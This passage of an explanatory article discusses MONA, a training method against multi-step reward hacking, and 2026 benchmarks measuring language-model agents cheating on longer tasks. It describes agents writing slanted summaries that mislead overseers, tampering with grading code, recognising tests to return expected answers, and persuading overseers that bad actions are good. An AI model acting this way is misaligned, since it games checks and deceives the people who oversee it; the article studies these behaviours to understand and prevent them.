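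They also tested whether the loan hack needed two coordinated steps by giving the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early on, the slanted summaries misled this copy too, so a single bad step was enough. Later, the trained agent learned to read its own hints better than the copy could, and the hack became multi-step.

Farquhar and colleagues also used the camera task to separate the effect of incentives from that of exploration. They started with a policy that always hacked, and it stopped hacking after training with MONA. MONA therefore does more than prevent an agent from discovering the exploit.

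### What the overseer has to foresee

The source of the approval matters as much as its accuracy. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed decision model and used the score of the model's decision as the approval. The agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but the reward hacking returned because slanted summaries led the fixed model to better-scoring decisions.

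They therefore rank sources of approval by how much each depends on results. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help with a plan they could complete themselves, but this also restricts the agent most. The next is an overseer who judges how useful the action looks, given that the agent will keep acting. A prediction market would allow more ambitious plans, but its traders might notice that slanted summaries lead to high scores and bid up the approval for them. The source that depends most on results is an overseer who waits for the real outcome and rewards it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

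Safer approval reduces performance when the overseer misses good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA can still surpass its overseer to some extent. If the approval is the value of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert under the original reward, because it picks the best next action instead of the expert's usual one.

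MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the agent could have written code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent could also try to persuade the overseer within a single step that a bad action is good, so MONA shares the weakness that Carroll and colleagues find in myopic objectives. An overseer who foresees the loss of trust would give clickbait low approval, but one fooled by the headline would not. A "step" can be anything from one web request to a long document, and if the designer makes it too large, an entire hack may fit inside it.

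Removing the incentive to hack does not guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model may have acquired a tendency to hack from elsewhere, an objection they credit to Richard Ngo. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough.

### Learned approval

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with a learned model. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best run showed no hacking, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

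The lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything will rarely complete a hack that takes many moves. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had a single run. The second classifier also needs examples labelled as hacks. Someone who can label them could penalise them directly, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise the hack.

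Heath calculated the 91.5% and 0.0% rates from the original team's released data, so they are not an independent replication either. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network.

### Hacking by language-model agents in longer tasks

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure whether language-model agents cheat more on longer tasks. They vary task length at test time, not the training horizon, so they don't test MONA's claim directly.

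*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests 13 models on tasks that offer shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading code. Overall exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. Rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. They rose more steeply for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

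Chain length may not explain the jump. Agents can check their own work in the first four tasks of a chain, and the fifth is the first with a hidden check. Agents may therefore cheat more because they can't verify their answer, and the design doesn't separate this effect from that of a longer chain.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's score on tests it can see and its score on hidden ones. The average gap grew with the size of the program the agent had to write, and the largest gap among tasks of more than 25,000 lines was 100 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that interactions between a program's parts multiply faster than the tests that check them. But an honest agent that gets those interactions wrong would also do worse on hidden tests, so the gap doesn't separate cheating from ordinary error. More capable models had smaller gaps, which could mean that they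 cheated less or that they made fewer errors.

Long runs also give an agent time to discover a hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the exploit, and after using it once, they almost always used it again. A short test could miss such a hack even if its reward is immediate. The repetition doesn't prove that the first hack caused the later ones, because some runs may have been more prone to hacking from the start.

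*SWE-Marathon* (2026) covers software tasks that take hours. Of the 20 tasks its reviewers audited, 15 had at least one run with an attempted hack. Some attempts took more than 30 or 40 steps, yet they used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest runs on the same task. Hacks that take so much less work than honest runs reverse the pattern in Camera Dropbox. If honest work takes 1,000 steps and a hack that earns the same reward takes 200, the hack's gap is negative from the 200th step until the honest work is finished. After that, the gap is zero without discounting and still negative with discounting. Shortening the horizon to 500 steps would favour the hack, as a short horizon favours the coin in the corridor, and lengthening it would at best produce a tie. The designer has to stop the hack from earning the reward, and the checks in *SWE-Marathon* did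 so in every run.
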